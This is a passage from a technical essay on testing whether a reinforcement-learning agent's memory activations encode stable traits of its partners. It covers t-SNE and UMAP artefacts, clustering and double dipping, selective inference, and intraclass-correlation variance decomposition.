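With 128 units the cancellation is only approximate. If noise of equal size in each unit adds 100 to the squared distances on average, the amount added varies between pairs with a standard deviation of $100\sqrt{2/128} = 12.5$. That is more than the difference of 8 between the two types, so some nearest neighbours would be the wrong type and the picture would blur. Bergam and colleagues also find that the invariance is no longer exact if the researcher runs PCA first, as many do, or uses UMAP, but in both cases they could still produce similar pictures from clusters of very different strength. UMAP's picture of the cell impostor had the same clusters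 in different places.

Bergam and colleagues prove that any picture t-SNE can produce can come from data arbitrarily close to a regular simplex, a shape in which every point is equally far from every other. They also started with 200 equidistant points, changed the squared distances by no more than 1%, and obtained strikingly different t-SNE pictures depending on which distances they changed. UMAP was just as unstable. Independent vectors in many dimensions are nearly equidistant, so the arrangement of points in a plot with one vector per episode may be mostly noise.

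### Added points and outliers

A single extra point can also hide real clusters. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated the clusters clearly. When they added one point at the average of the data, the two clusters disappeared from the plot. In so many dimensions, the original points are nearly equidistant from each other, but the squared distance from each of them to the average is only about half as large. The added point therefore became the nearest neighbour of most points and took much of the affinity that had held the clusters together. PCA was almost unaffected, and UMAP was less affected than t-SNE by a single point.

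An experimenter could add such a point by accident, for example by including each partner's average vector as a marker or by padding short episodes with zeros. It is safer to leave these rows out when computing the plot. The risk is greatest with one vector per episode, because in dense recordings each vector is usually closer to those from adjacent steps than to the average.

Outliers have the opposite problem, because t-SNE pulls them in. A vector's affinities add up to 1 however far it is from everything else, so it always has neighbours that attract it. Bergam and colleagues prove that, in a large t-SNE picture, the gap between one point and all the others can't be much more than about 3.3 times the width of the rest. In practice they seldom saw a gap above 0.2 times that width. In a dataset of 5,050 bank customers, 50 of whom had committed fraud, t-SNE mixed the fraudsters with the other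 customers, while PCA kept most of them apart. UMAP also absorbed outliers, often placing them deep inside clusters.

If one tag partner played unlike any other, and the agent's memory vectors from those games were far from all the rest, t-SNE could still plot them at the edge of the bold cluster. The distances in 128 dimensions would make the difference obvious.

### The case for these methods

Bergam and colleagues acknowledge that t-SNE will separate clusters in the picture if they are sufficiently compact and well separated in the data, as earlier proofs by Linderman and Steinerberger and by Arora, Hu and Kothari establish. But an experimenter wants to infer clusters in the data from clusters in the picture, and the proofs don't cover that inference. Real data may also fail to meet the proofs' conditions. Yang, Chen and Corander reported in 2021 that t-SNE failed to show the clusters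 in several well-clustered real datasets, even with reasonable tuning.

Part of t-SNE's success comes from its opening phase, early exaggeration, which multiplies the attraction between neighbours so that clusters form quickly. Coda and colleagues warn that this phase can create false clusters in weakly clustered data unless it stops in time.

Other faults come from the initial layout, and researchers can fix them by changing it. In *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure in both t-SNE and UMAP*, Kobak and Linderman (2021) embedded 7,000 points sampled from a circle with a little noise. From a random layout, t-SNE produced a knot and UMAP a torn web. Both produced a circle when t-SNE started from the first two principal components and UMAP from a layout computed from its neighbour graph.

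They found the same with large sets of cell measurements. In one set, the correlation between distances in the data and distances in the t-SNE picture rose from 0.32 with a random start to 0.59 with a PCA start. For UMAP, it rose from 0.41 with a random start to 0.70 with the graph-based start. These starts also made pictures of subsets of the data far more repeatable. They conclude that an informative start should be the default, and *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics* (Kobak and Berens, 2019) recommends one as part of a longer protocol. But in another set, the correlation between distances was only about 0.3 even with an informative start.

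In the 128-unit example, the first two principal components track position and time. If t-SNE or UMAP starts from these components, the large-scale arrangement of the clusters would initially reflect position and time, and might well continue to do so. This arrangement would be more faithful to the activations, but readers could learn little about the partner from it.

In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the full data with its 30 nearest in the two-dimensional picture. On average, the two lists shared less than 30% of their combined members, or fewer than about 14 of the 30 cells. Groups of cells that were all close together looked the same in the picture as groups that were all far apart. Chari and Pachter also placed uniformly random points into a UMAP picture already fitted to cells, and the random points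 took on the cells' structure. New episodes added to an existing UMAP picture could likewise take on the structure of the episodes it was fitted to.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reply that these measures are inadequate. They agree that the pictures don't preserve distances, but argue from measures of neighbourhood and class preservation that the pictures contain useful biological information. This defence is reasonable, because if a vector loses half of its nearest neighbours but the replacements come from the same type of partner, the picture still shows the types correctly. However, Chari and Pachter also tried to predict a cell's label from the labels of its neighbours, and this consistently worked less well in two dimensions than in more.

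The dispute matters less for claims about traits than it does in biology, because the experimenter has the full activation vectors and knows each partner's type. A plot can suggest a pattern worth testing, and the experimenter can then test it on all 128 numbers in each vector instead of relying on the plot.

### How one episode becomes an island

Agent recordings have a further problem that most cell measurements don't, because cells are separate samples. An agent's consecutive memory vectors are nearly identical, and t-SNE and UMAP work largely by keeping near-identical points together.

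Suppose the memory vector takes a random step of length 1 at each timestep. After $m$ steps it is about $\sqrt{m}$ away from where it was. With n_neighbors at 15, a vector's nearest neighbours are the seven or eight steps before it and the seven or eight after it, all within a distance of about 2.8. Unless a vector from another episode is closer than that, every connection in UMAP's graph stays within one episode, and the graph splits into 200 separate pieces, one per episode, with no attraction between them. With a perplexity of 30, t-SNE likewise gives nearly all its affinity to neighbouring steps.

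If the experimenter plots only one episode for each of the ten partners, the plot shows ten islands, each in a single colour. It would look the same if all ten partners were copies of one policy, so the islands are not evidence that the agent's memory distinguishes between partners. The 200 points in each island come from a single episode, so they count as only one observation for identifying a partner.

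A single event can also create a misleading cluster within a larger plot. If a cautious partner gets stuck behind a wall for 150 steps, the agent's observations and memory vector hardly change. The 150 vectors form a dense clump, all from one partner, which an experimenter could easily mistake for a distinct, passive type of player.

Recording a second episode with each partner exposes the error. If the islands represent partners, the new vectors will join the existing islands, but if they represent episodes, the new vectors will form islands of their own, for a total of twenty. If the data already include more than one episode per partner, colouring the points by episode shows the same thing without new recordings.

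Raising n_neighbors above 199 forces some connections to leave the episode, because each vector has only 199 others in its episode. But the weights still add up to only about 7.6, and most of that goes to the neighbouring steps. A better remedy is to exclude vectors from the same episode when listing each vector's neighbours. Another is to keep one vector per episode, all from the same timestep. *JAXAHT*'s picture of its kitchen teammates has one point per episode, so something other than single episodes must explain its regions. For tag, keeping one vector per episode leaves 200 points, and McInnes and colleagues advise care with fewer than 500 because UMAP's approximations work less well on small datasets.

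### Checks on a t-SNE or UMAP picture

The easiest check is to run the method again with other random seeds and settings. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich, 2025) shows two UMAP pictures of the same brain-fibre data, made with identical settings. A class that is whole in one picture is split in two by another class in the other picture. The paper also reports t-SNE runs at different perplexities on three clear clusters of 50 points. At a perplexity of 2, each cluster broke into many fragments. At 68 the picture showed three groups, and at 149 most of the affinity was between points from different clusters. For tag, it would be sensible to try perplexities from 5 to several hundred. Starting every run from the same PCA layout makes the pictures more alike whether or not they are right, so some of the runs should start from random layouts.

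Precision and recall can locate the errors in a single picture. Each vector has two lists of nearest neighbours, one from the original 128 dimensions and one from the picture. Precision is the share of the picture's list that also appears in the original list, so it is low where the picture places vectors together that were not originally neighbours. Recall is the share of the original list that also appears in the picture's list, so it is low where the picture separates original neighbours. If the original list has 30 vectors, the picture's list has 60 and they share 24, precision is 0.4 and recall is 0.8. Colouring each point by these scores shows which parts of the picture are unreliable.

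Van der Hoorn and colleagues define precision and recall differently, using labels and the neighbour graph that the method builds before drawing. Their precision is the share of a vector's connection weight that goes to vectors with the same label. Their recall measures how well the vectors with one label connect to each other. In the brain-fibre example, recall showed that the divided class was fully connected in the graph, so the split came from the drawing stage. The drawing stage cannot recover expected groups that are missing from the graph.

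These label-based scores can be misleading for agents. When neighbours come from the same episode, they share a partner and therefore a label, so precision will be close to 1 even if the agent's memory contains nothing about the partner's type. Connections within an episode must be removed before the scores are computed. Van der Hoorn and colleagues also use the scores to choose the perplexity. If an experimenter does this with trait labels, they select the setting that best shows the trait, so the picture is no longer independent evidence for it.

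The same procedure should also run on data without the trait, such as the artificial episodes from the PCA section, which change as gradually as the real ones. If they form similar islands, gradual change is enough to explain the islands in the real data. Shuffled vectors are too weak a test, as they were for PCA. A second comparison recolours the same plot, with five randomly chosen partners labelled "bold". If each partner has its own island, the random colouring will look as clean as the true one.

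The last check uses the original 128-dimensional vectors instead of the picture. For each vector, it finds the nearest neighbours among vectors from other partners and counts how many come from a partner of the same type. A bold partner has four other bold partners and five cautious ones, so the share expected by chance is 4 in 9, or 44%. The comparison should use only vectors from the same timestep, with the same roles and distance between the players, because otherwise a memory that records only "near" would raise the share. A share of 80% for most partners would be good evidence that the agent's memory reflects the partner's type, even if the picture shows a shapeless cloud. If the share is near 44%, the islands in the picture most likely reflect individual partners, episodes or circumstances.

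## Testing whether the clusters are real

With a projection, an experimenter decides by eye where one cluster ends and another begins. A clustering algorithm follows a fixed rule, so other people can repeat the result. But many of these algorithms return clusters even when the data have none.

### What clustering algorithms assume

For k-means, the experimenter chooses the number of clusters, $k$. The algorithm places $k$ centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. This lowers the total squared distance between the vectors and their centres,

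$$W_k = \sum_{c=1}^{k}\sum_{i \in c}\|x_i - m_c\|^2$$

where $m_c$ is the centre of cluster $c$. The method suits round clusters of similar width, and it always returns $k$ of them. If the data form one elongated cloud and $k$ is 2, it cuts the cloud in half across its longest direction. In the 128-unit example, that direction tracks the agent's position. If positions follow a normal distribution, cutting there lowers the average squared distance by about 16, while separating bold from cautious partners lowers it by 1. k-means would therefore return the left and right halves of the map.

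A Gaussian mixture describes the data as a sum of $k$ bell-shaped distributions, each with its own centre, shape and share of the vectors. It gives each vector a probability of belonging to each distribution. Clusters can be elongated and differ in size, but describing the shape of one cluster in 128 dimensions takes 8,256 numbers. Researchers often fit mixtures with several values of $k$ and compare them using a score that penalises extra parameters. For data from a single normal distribution, this usually selects $k = 1$. It can still select a larger $k$ for a single curved cloud, because several bell-shaped distributions fit a curve better than one does.

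HDBSCAN finds crowded regions separated by sparser ones. It links vectors that have enough close neighbours, tightens the definition of "close" step by step, and keeps the groups that survive over a wide range of definitions. The experimenter sets a minimum cluster size instead of the number of clusters. Clusters can have any shape, and the algorithm labels the remaining vectors as noise. If the vectors have no real cluster structure, it may label them all as noise or find a few small clusters where points happen to clump. Agent recordings also contain dense regions unrelated to agent type, such as the 150 near-identical vectors from a partner stuck behind a wall.

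The noise label is useful, but researchers sometimes remove it. Remman and Lekkas (2024), in *Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Trajectory Clustering*, clustered trajectory segments from a policy that drives a car out of a valley. Their density-based method labelled many segments as noise, and they then assigned each of these to the nearest cluster. This gave every segment a behaviour label, but the final clusters no longer show how many segments lay outside any dense group.

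### Clustering the activations or the picture

Distances between the original 128-dimensional vectors are accurate, but noise in many units can hide a difference that involves only a few. PCA removes some of this noise, but it can also discard the trait. In the 128-unit example, k-means with $k = 2$ would separate the vectors by the partner's type after the experimenter regressed out position and time.

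Clustering a t-SNE or UMAP picture is riskier, because the algorithm uses distances in the picture as if they were real distances between activations. If the picture splits one group in two, or shows a single episode as an island, the algorithm will report each half or island as a cluster, and a silhouette score computed from the picture can seem to confirm it. Density clustering is especially unsuitable because these pictures lose most differences in density.

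Remman and Lekkas clustered their policy's activations in the original 64 dimensions and found 17 clusters. After reducing the data to 13 dimensions with PaCMAP, a relative of t-SNE and UMAP, they found 42. They prefer the 42 because some of the 17 mixed different behaviours, such as accelerating left and accelerating right, which is a fair reason if the aim is to describe behaviour. But they chose PaCMAP's main setting by looking for the clearest separation in two-dimensional plots, so neither 17 nor 42 is a reliable count of the policy's behaviours.

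Coda and colleagues propose clustering the original data before drawing it, rather than after. Their method draws each cluster separately, then moves and rotates the drawings to match the original distances between clusters as closely as it can. This prevents the drawing from creating false clusters, though the clustering itself can still be wrong.

### Why a cluster always passes its own test

Suppose an experimenter draws 200 numbers from one normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then splits them at the mean. The upper half averages about 0.80 and the lower half about −0.80. Within each half, the standard deviation is only 0.60. A t-test comparing the two halves gives

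$$t = \frac{0.80-(-0.80)}{0.60\sqrt{1/100+1/100}} \approx 19$$

A $t$ value above 2 usually counts as significant, so the result looks overwhelming even though there is only one group. More data make the problem worse, raising $t$ to about 265 with 40,000 numbers.

The t-test assumes that the groups were chosen without looking at the data being tested. Statisticians call using the same data to find clusters and then test them "double dipping". In *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), Neufeld, Perry and Witten simulated how it affects 90% confidence intervals for the difference between two clusters. The intervals contained the true value 91% of the time when the data had a strong difference, but only 37% of the time when there was no real difference.

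The error can be just as large in real data. In *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) clustered measurements of 600 cells of one type into three groups. They used hierarchical clustering, which starts with each cell as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters. An ordinary test found a difference between every pair of the final clusters, with p-values below $10^{-307}$.

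Comparing clusters on a variable that wasn't used to form them, such as the partner's type, avoids this circularity. A difference would show that the clusters carry information about partners, but not that the vectors form separate groups. If activations change smoothly with the partner's boldness, splitting them at any point along that range gives one group with bolder partners than the other.

### Held-out data

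The usual form of data splitting, which finds the clusters in one half of the data and tests them in the other, does not solve this problem. Suppose the experimenter uses 100 of the 200 numbers to place the boundary near 0, then sorts the other 100 by which side they fall on. This sorting makes the two new groups differ, and $t$ is about 13. Gao and colleagues found the same problem when they used nearest neighbours to assign new observations to clusters.

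The remedy works if the experimenter clusters partners instead of vectors. For example, the experimenter can group ten partners by their average vectors in the first ten episodes, then compare the same groups in the last ten. The later recordings don't affect which group a partner is in. *Testing Clustered Equal Predictive Ability with Unknown Clusters* (2025) simulates this design for forecasts of many units over time. Forming and testing the clusters on the same data produced false positives in 82% to 100% of runs. Forming the clusters from the first 20% of the period and testing on later data, after a short gap, reduced the false positive rate to between 4% and 7.4%.

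Neufeld and colleagues describe another option, data thinning, which splits each measurement into two independent parts. If a measurement $Y$ is normal with known variance $\sigma^2$, the experimenter draws random noise $\zeta$ with variance $\sigma^2/4$ and computes

$$Y_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}Y + \zeta, \qquad Y_2 = Y - Y_1$$

The experimenter forms the clusters from $Y_1$ and tests them on $Y_2$. This would remove the false difference in the 200 numbers. The assumptions are doubtful for activations, because many units only take values between −1 and 1 and nobody knows $\sigma^2$ in advance.

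### Selective inference

Gao and colleagues keep all the data for both steps and correct the p-value instead. They ask how often a difference this large would occur among datasets that produce the same two clusters, if the true averages were equal:

$$P\big(\|\bar X_1 - \bar X_2\| \ge \text{observed difference} \;\big|\; \text{the algorithm returns clusters 1 and 2}\big)$$

To compute a version of this, they move the two clusters closer together or further apart and record the distances at which the algorithm still finds them. In one example, the clusters are 4 apart and the algorithm finds them at any distance of 2.8 or more. If $D$ is the distance that noise would produce between two groups chosen in advance, the p-value is $P(D \ge 4)/P(D \ge 2.8)$. A distance of 4 may be very unlikely for groups chosen in advance but quite ordinary for clusters that the algorithm finds only when they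 are at least 2.8 apart.

For the 600 cells of one type, Gao and colleagues got corrected p-values of 0.20, 0.27 and 0.70. When they mixed three types of cell, the clusters matched the types almost exactly and every corrected p-value was below $10^{-27}$.

The test can miss real differences. In measurements of penguins, it gave p-values between 0.07 and 0.71 for three pairs of clusters that contained different species and looked well separated. *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence* (2025) reports a more powerful version that adds a little randomness to the clustering. *Statistical Testing Framework for Clustering Pipelines by Selective Inference* (2026) extends the test to also cover the steps before clustering.

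Gao and colleagues also assume that the observations are independent and that the size of the noise is known. Consecutive memory vectors are not independent, so the experimenter should use one vector per episode. Gao and colleagues estimated the noise from more than 9,000 cells left out of the analysis, and an experimenter with a simulator can record extra episodes to estimate it.

A significant result means the clusters' true averages differ, which can happen without distinct types. *Testing Clustered Equal Predictive Ability with Unknown Clusters* finds that when units vary within the true groups, selective tests can detect a difference between the estimated clusters even though the true groups have none. In tag, partners spread evenly from cautious to bold would also pass the test, because the bolder half does differ from the more cautious half.

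### Choosing the number of clusters

The gap statistic is better suited to asking whether there are separate groups at all. It compares $W_k$ with its value in reference data that have no clusters, usually points spread evenly over the same range:

$$\text{Gap}(k) = E[\log W_k^{\text{ref}}] - \log W_k$$

Splitting evenly spread numbers in the middle lowers $W$ by 75%, but splitting normally distributed numbers lowers it by only 64%, so the gap shrinks from $k = 1$ to $k = 2$, which indicates one cluster. The partner-type component in the 128-unit example has two tight groups at +1 and −1, and splitting it lowers $W$ by 98%, so the gap grows, which supports at least two clusters. For recordings with many steps per episode, using evenly spread points as the reference makes clusters too easy to find, because those points lack the gradual change of real episodes. The artificial episodes from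 the PCA section are a better reference.

Researchers also repeat the clustering on random subsets of the data and check whether the same groups appear. For agents, each subset should leave out whole partners or episodes, because leaving out only individual steps keeps nearly identical vectors in the subset. Groups that change from run to run are poor evidence of types. But stable groups can still be artificial, since k-means will split a single elongated cloud of points across the middle every time.

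### Agreement with known labels

The experimenter knows each partner's type and can check whether the clusters match. The adjusted Rand index counts pairs of vectors. If $a$ pairs share both a cluster and a label, $A$ pairs share a cluster, $B$ pairs share a label and there are $N$ pairs in total, then

$$\text{ARI} = \frac{a - AB/N}{(A+B)/2 - AB/N}$$

The term $AB/N$ is the number of matching pairs expected by chance, so random clusters score about 0 and a perfect match scores 1. Normalised mutual information measures how much the cluster $C$ and the label $L$ reveal about each other. One common version is

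$$\text{NMI} = \frac{2\,I(C;L)}{H(C)+H(L)}$$

For 200 tag episodes with one vector each, three possible clusterings get these scores against the partner's type:

| Clustering | ARI | NMI |
|---|---|---|
| Two clusters, each 80% one type | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Ten clusters, one for each partner | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| 200 clusters, one for each episode | 0 | 0.23 |

The last clustering is useless, but its NMI is well above zero because this version of NMI does not correct for chance. The ten-cluster result separates the types perfectly but gets a low ARI because it splits each type into five clusters. Experimenters should therefore decide before clustering whether they expect clusters to match partners or types, and report the number of clusters with the score.

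Clusters can agree closely with partner type because they reflect something else, such as the map. Suppose 90% of games with bold partners take place on an open map and 90% of games with cautious partners on a walled one. Clusters that match the map exactly, with no other information about the partner, would still have an ARI of 0.64 with partner type. If bold partners always played on one map and cautious partners on the other, those clusters would have an ARI of 1 with both map and partner type. Role can cause the same problem if bold partners spend most of the game as chaser. The experimenter should compute the same score for map, role, starting position and episode, then repeat the comparison with partner type within each map and role.

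### Routes in a maze

Liu and Borisyuk (2024), in *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, clustered the activations of agents that find a hidden target in a maze where a pink wall sometimes blocks a shortcut. They recorded each agent's 64-unit recurrent layer over 100 episodes, projected the vectors with UMAP and ran k-means on the projection with $k = 4$. In well-trained agents, the clusters often matched segments of the route. The clusters separated the final corridor from the area below it, and often separated trips through the shortcut from trips by the longer route.

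The main evidence doesn't depend on those clusters. Liu and Borisyuk also defined four sets of timesteps by where the agent was and which route it took in that episode, then measured the distances between the sets in the original 64 dimensions. The vectors from before the shortcut and those from before the long route moved further apart during training, and agents with a larger separation between these two sets used the shortcut more.

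The pink wall could explain part of this relationship, because it is visible only when the shortcut is closed. But the relationship remained when Liu and Borisyuk used only episodes with an open shortcut. They also moved agents along trajectories copied from one agent's actions, so that changes in an agent's behaviour could not change what it saw.

These results support the claim that the recurrent layer distinguishes routes before the agent has completed them. Liu and Borisyuk interpret this as encoding a plan, which is harder to establish. Even at the same position, an agent heading for the shortcut faces a different direction and has a different recent history from one heading for the long route, and the clusters could reflect those differences instead. Under either interpretation, the clusters are not evidence of a trait, because the route an agent is taking is temporary.

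### Phases of a running robot

Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies*, choose the number of clusters by how predictable the movement between them is. They recorded 5,000 steps of HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, projected them with UMAP and applied hierarchical clustering with 2 to 20 clusters. They then selected the number with the lowest transition entropy,

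$$H_c = -\sum_i w_i \sum_j P_{ij}\log P_{ij}$$

where $w_i$ is the share of steps in cluster $i$ and $P_{ij}$ is the probability that the next step is in cluster $j$. This gave ten clusters, which correspond to phases such as landing on the front leg. Most clusters had one usual successor. From one airborne phase, the robot either returned to the start of a short cycle or entered a longer one, about equally often.

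The evidence supports the claim that this robot's movement follows a repeating sequence with a branch. The paper also concludes that the policy "internally acquires" the phases, but the researchers clustered the robot's posture and speed, not the network's activations. The robot's body and the ground could produce much of the cycle.

Choosing clusters for low transition entropy can also select the wrong ones. Suppose each of ten clusters lasts 100 steps on average and is then followed by one of the others at random. The next step is nearly always in the same cluster, so the entropy is only 0.11 bits. A clear cycle that changes cluster at every step, moving to the usual next cluster 90% of the time and to a single alternative otherwise, has a higher entropy of 0.47 bits. If memory vectors change slowly, the criterion would favour a few long-lasting clusters.

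In a second paper, *Visualizing Latent Phase Structures in Locomotion Policies* (2026), Yasui, Matuki and Sato identify this flaw and replace the criterion with

$$C_{\text{ext}} = \sum_i w_i\,(1-P_{ii})\max_{j \ne i}P_{ij}$$

which is high when the robot changes cluster often and usually moves to the same next one. They also add each step's action, next state and next action to the data before clustering. Across ten runs, the average score rose from 0.17 to 0.46 for a four-legged robot and from 0.78 to 0.85 for HalfCheetah. For a third robot, Walker2D, it was only 0.02 even with the new method.

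Part of the improvement is probably built in, because if the next state helps to determine a step's cluster, the cluster will help to predict what comes next. The new score also depends on how often the simulator records a step. HalfCheetah's phases last about one step each, so recording twice as often would lower the score by producing more steps that stay in the same phase.

Transitions can be perfectly predictable even when there are no distinct phases. If a point moves around a circle at constant speed, it might cover a tenth of the circle per step. The experimenter can then divide the circle into ten equal arcs, starting anywhere, and each arc will always lead to the next. This makes $H_c$ zero and $C_{\text{ext}}$ 1, although the movement has no natural divisions.

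### Traits that vary continuously

Many traits are like the circle in this respect. Suppose the agent's memory vector perfectly records a partner's speed along one direction, and the partners' speeds are spread evenly between slow and fast. The vectors then form a continuous streak. k-means will cut the streak into as many pieces as the experimenter requests, and the gap statistic will correctly indicate one cluster. A regression could still predict each partner's speed from the vectors, so the lack of clusters is not evidence that the trait isn't encoded.

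A small sample of partners can make a continuous trait look like types. If the experimenter draws ten speeds at random from a uniform distribution, the widest gap between neighbouring speeds is on average 2.8 times the mean gap. Splitting the partners at that gap gives a "slow" and a "fast" group, which reappear in every new episode because each partner keeps its speed. The experimenter can also create the groups by building five slow partners and five fast ones. To distinguish types from a continuum, the experimenter has to add partners with intermediate speeds and check whether their vectors fall between the two groups or join one of them.

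## Measuring how much of the variation is stable

The experimenter can measure how much of the variation in the agent's activations is associated with the partner and recurs whenever that partner plays again. This applies both to traits that come in types and to traits that vary continuously.

### Partner, episode and timestep

Take one coordinate of the tag agent's memory vector, either a single unit or a direction such as a principal component. Its value at timestep $t$ of episode $e$ with partner $p$ is

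$$x_{pet} = \mu + a_p + b_{pe} + c_{pet}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average. The partner effect $a_p$ is the same in all of that partner's games. The episode effect $b_{pe}$ covers whatever is peculiar to one game, such as the starting position, and $c_{pet}$ covers what changes during the game, such as the distance between the players. If the three are uncorrelated, their variances add up, and the partner's share is

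$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_P^2}{\sigma_P^2+\sigma_E^2+\sigma_T^2}$$

Statisticians call the partners' share of the variance the intraclass correlation, because it is also the correlation between two measurements of the same partner in different episodes. Suppose the variances are 1 for partners, 3 for episodes and 16 for timesteps. Partners then account for 1/20, or 5%, of the variance in single-timestep measurements.

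To estimate $\sigma_P^2$, it isn't enough to take the variance of the ten partners' averages, since those would differ a little by chance even if all ten partners were copies of one policy. With one value per episode and $K$ episodes per partner, let $W$ be the variance within partners and $B$ be $K$ times the variance of the partners' averages. Then

$$\hat\sigma_P^2 = \frac{B-W}{K}, \qquad \widehat{\text{ICC}} = \frac{B-W}{B+(K-1)W}$$

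For identical partners, $B$ and $W$ are equal on average, so the estimate is close to zero and sometimes negative.

Information about the partner builds up during an episode, so pooling all timesteps understates the partner effect late in the game. Computing the ICC separately at steps 10, 50, 100 and 200 avoids this and shows when the partner effect appears.

The ICC also depends on which partners the experimenter picked. In tag, ten partners from the extremes of boldness would give a higher ICC than ten ordinary ones, even with the same network. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) applies the ICC to AI agents that attempt the same tasks repeatedly, and points out that it reflects both how much the tasks differ and how consistent the agent is. In behavioural ecology, *A guide for studying among-individual behavioral variation from movement data* (Hertel, Niemelä and colleagues,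 2020) warns against using the ICC to compare how much individuals differ in two groups, because it also depends on how variable each individual is. The three variances are therefore worth reporting alongside the ICC.

### What averaging does to the share

Averaging the coordinate over a 200-step episode would cut the timestep variance from 16 to 0.08 if the steps were independent. But neighbouring steps resemble each other. If the correlation between them is $\phi$, and it falls to $\phi^k$ for steps $k$ apart, then $n$ steps are worth only about

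$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx n\,\frac{1-\phi}{1+\phi}$$

independent ones. For $\phi = 0.9$ and $n = 200$ this effective sample size is 10.5 (the exact figure is 11). The timestep variance falls to about 1.45, and the partner's share rises to 1/(1 + 3 + 1.45), or 18%.

Longer episodes would not help much, because averaging within an episode leaves the episode variance of 3 unchanged. Even an endless episode would give a share of only 1/(1 + 3) = 25%. *Generalized reliability based on distances* (Xu, Reiss and Cribben, 2019) similarly warns that longer brain scans can't remove a difference in a person's underlying brain activity between scans. In the paper's simulations of connectivity between brain regions, doubling the length of a scan doubled the signal-to-noise ratio when time points were independent, but multiplied it by only about 1.6 when neighbouring time points correlated at 0.9.

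More episodes do help. If one episode's average has an ICC of $\rho$, the average over $m$ episodes has

$$\rho_m = \frac{m\rho}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

which psychologists know as the Spearman–Brown formula. With $\rho = 0.184$ and $m = 20$, the partner's share reaches 82%.

| What counts as one measurement | Partner variance | Episode variance | Timestep variance | Partner's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
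| One timestep | 1 | 3 | 16 | 5% |
| Average over one episode | 1 | 3 | 1.45 | 18% |
| Average over 20 episodes | 1 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 82% |

All three percentages are intraclass correlations (ICCs) for the same network. *ICCDesign* (2026) presents software for planning reliability studies with any of ten versions of the ICC, and warns that choosing the wrong version can mislead. An ICC is also hard to interpret unless the researcher states what counted as one measurement.

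The 82% measures how precisely 20 episodes estimate the partner effect. It doesn't mean that the agent's memory is mostly about its partner, because averaging removed nearly all the variation due to position, distance and roles. Any comparison between the trait and those transient states has to use the first row. The policy chooses its action from the vector at a single step, where the transient states cause sixteen times as much variation as the partner effect.

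### Slow states that pass for traits

Suppose the experimenter records only one episode with each partner and checks stability by comparing the average over the first 100 steps with the average over the last 100. With the variances above, the two halves correlate at 0.61 across partners. This overstates the stability, because the halves share an episode as well as a partner. Halves taken from different episodes with the same partner would correlate at only 0.15.

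Any state that changes slowly enough has this effect. If neighbouring steps correlated at 0.999 instead of 0.9, averaging over 200 steps would leave 94% of the timestep variance. An agent that spends most of a game near the wall where it started might have such a state, and data from that game alone could not distinguish the state from a trait of the partner.

Studies that retest animals after different intervals find the same pattern. In *Personality in juvenile Atlantic cod ecotypes and implications for fisheries management*, differences between individual fish accounted for 80% and 56% of the variance in distance travelled when the tests were close together, and for 48% and 36% when they were further apart. The uncertainty intervals are wide and overlap, so the size of the drop is unclear. *Intrinsic individual variation in daily activity onset and plastic responses*, a study of great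 tits, also found higher repeatability over short periods. It suggests that weather, food supply and perhaps a bird's internal state change slowly, so measurements taken close together are similar partly because these conditions are similar.

Psychologists handle this case with the STARTS model, which splits repeated measurements into a stable trait, a slowly changing component that carries over from one occasion to the next, and a momentary state (*Longitudinal relations between child emotional difficulties and parent-child closeness*). Separating the slow component from the trait requires measurements on several occasions. For tag, that means several episodes with each partner, spaced well apart if an agent's memory carries over between episodes.

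Slow change can also create false evidence about transient states. *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* (Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein, 2018) showed that even weak correlations over time can make brain cells appear to represent the value of an action when they don't. *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* describes their check as pairing the neural recording from one session with the behaviour from other sessions. An experimenter who finds that a unit's activity correlates with the distance between the tag players can similarly correlate its activity in one episode with the distances from other episodes. If these mismatched correlations are often as high as the original correlation, gradual change is enough to explain it.

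### Traits that appear only in some circumstances

A partner may be bold on an open map and no different from anyone else among walls. If every partner plays on every map, the experimenter can add two terms to the model:

$$x_{pket} = \mu + a_p + m_k + g_{pk} + b_{pke} + c_{pket}$$

Here $m_k$ is the effect of map $k$ on all partners alike, and $g_{pk}$ is the partner-by-circumstance term, the part of a partner's effect that is specific to that map. Suppose the coordinate averages +2 with bold partners and −2 with cautious ones on the open map, and 0 with both on the walled map. Over equal numbers of games on each map, the averages are +1 and −1. An experimenter who pools the maps would report a general trait, even though a partner's value on the open map doesn't help predict its value on the walled map.

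This partner-by-circumstance term is still stable if the difference reappears in new games on the open map. Hertel and colleagues describe such a case in perch, which swim more in warmer water. Individual perch differ in how strongly they respond, so they differ more from each other at high temperatures. In tag, the experimenter should check how the partners behave among walls. If bold and cautious partners play alike there, the agent has no difference to encode, but if they still play differently, the agent probably can't see enough of them.

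Without a crossed design, the map effect can inflate the partner's share. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) explains the equivalent error in evaluations of AI agents. Pooling raw scores from several tasks counts differences between the tasks as differences between the agents' results, which raises the pooled ICC above its value on any single task.

### Many dimensions at once

The same reasoning applies to whole memory vectors if distances replace variances. Xu and colleagues define

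$$\text{ICC} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared distance within individuals}}{\text{mean squared distance between individuals}}$$

which equals the ordinary ICC when there is only one dimension. With 128 dimensions, it is the partner's share of the total variance. In the 128-unit example, the overall ICC would be only about 0.02, although along the third component, which tracks the partner's type, it would be about 0.98. A low overall value therefore doesn't rule out a stable trait in a few directions. If the experimenter searches for the direction with the highest ICC, its value needs confirming on partners who played no part in the search.

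Grover, Al-Shedivat and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Policy Representations in Multiagent Systems*, used a related score for learned embeddings. If $t_a^{(i)}$ is the embedding of agent $i$'s episode $a$, and there are $n$ agents with $n_i$ episodes each, the score is

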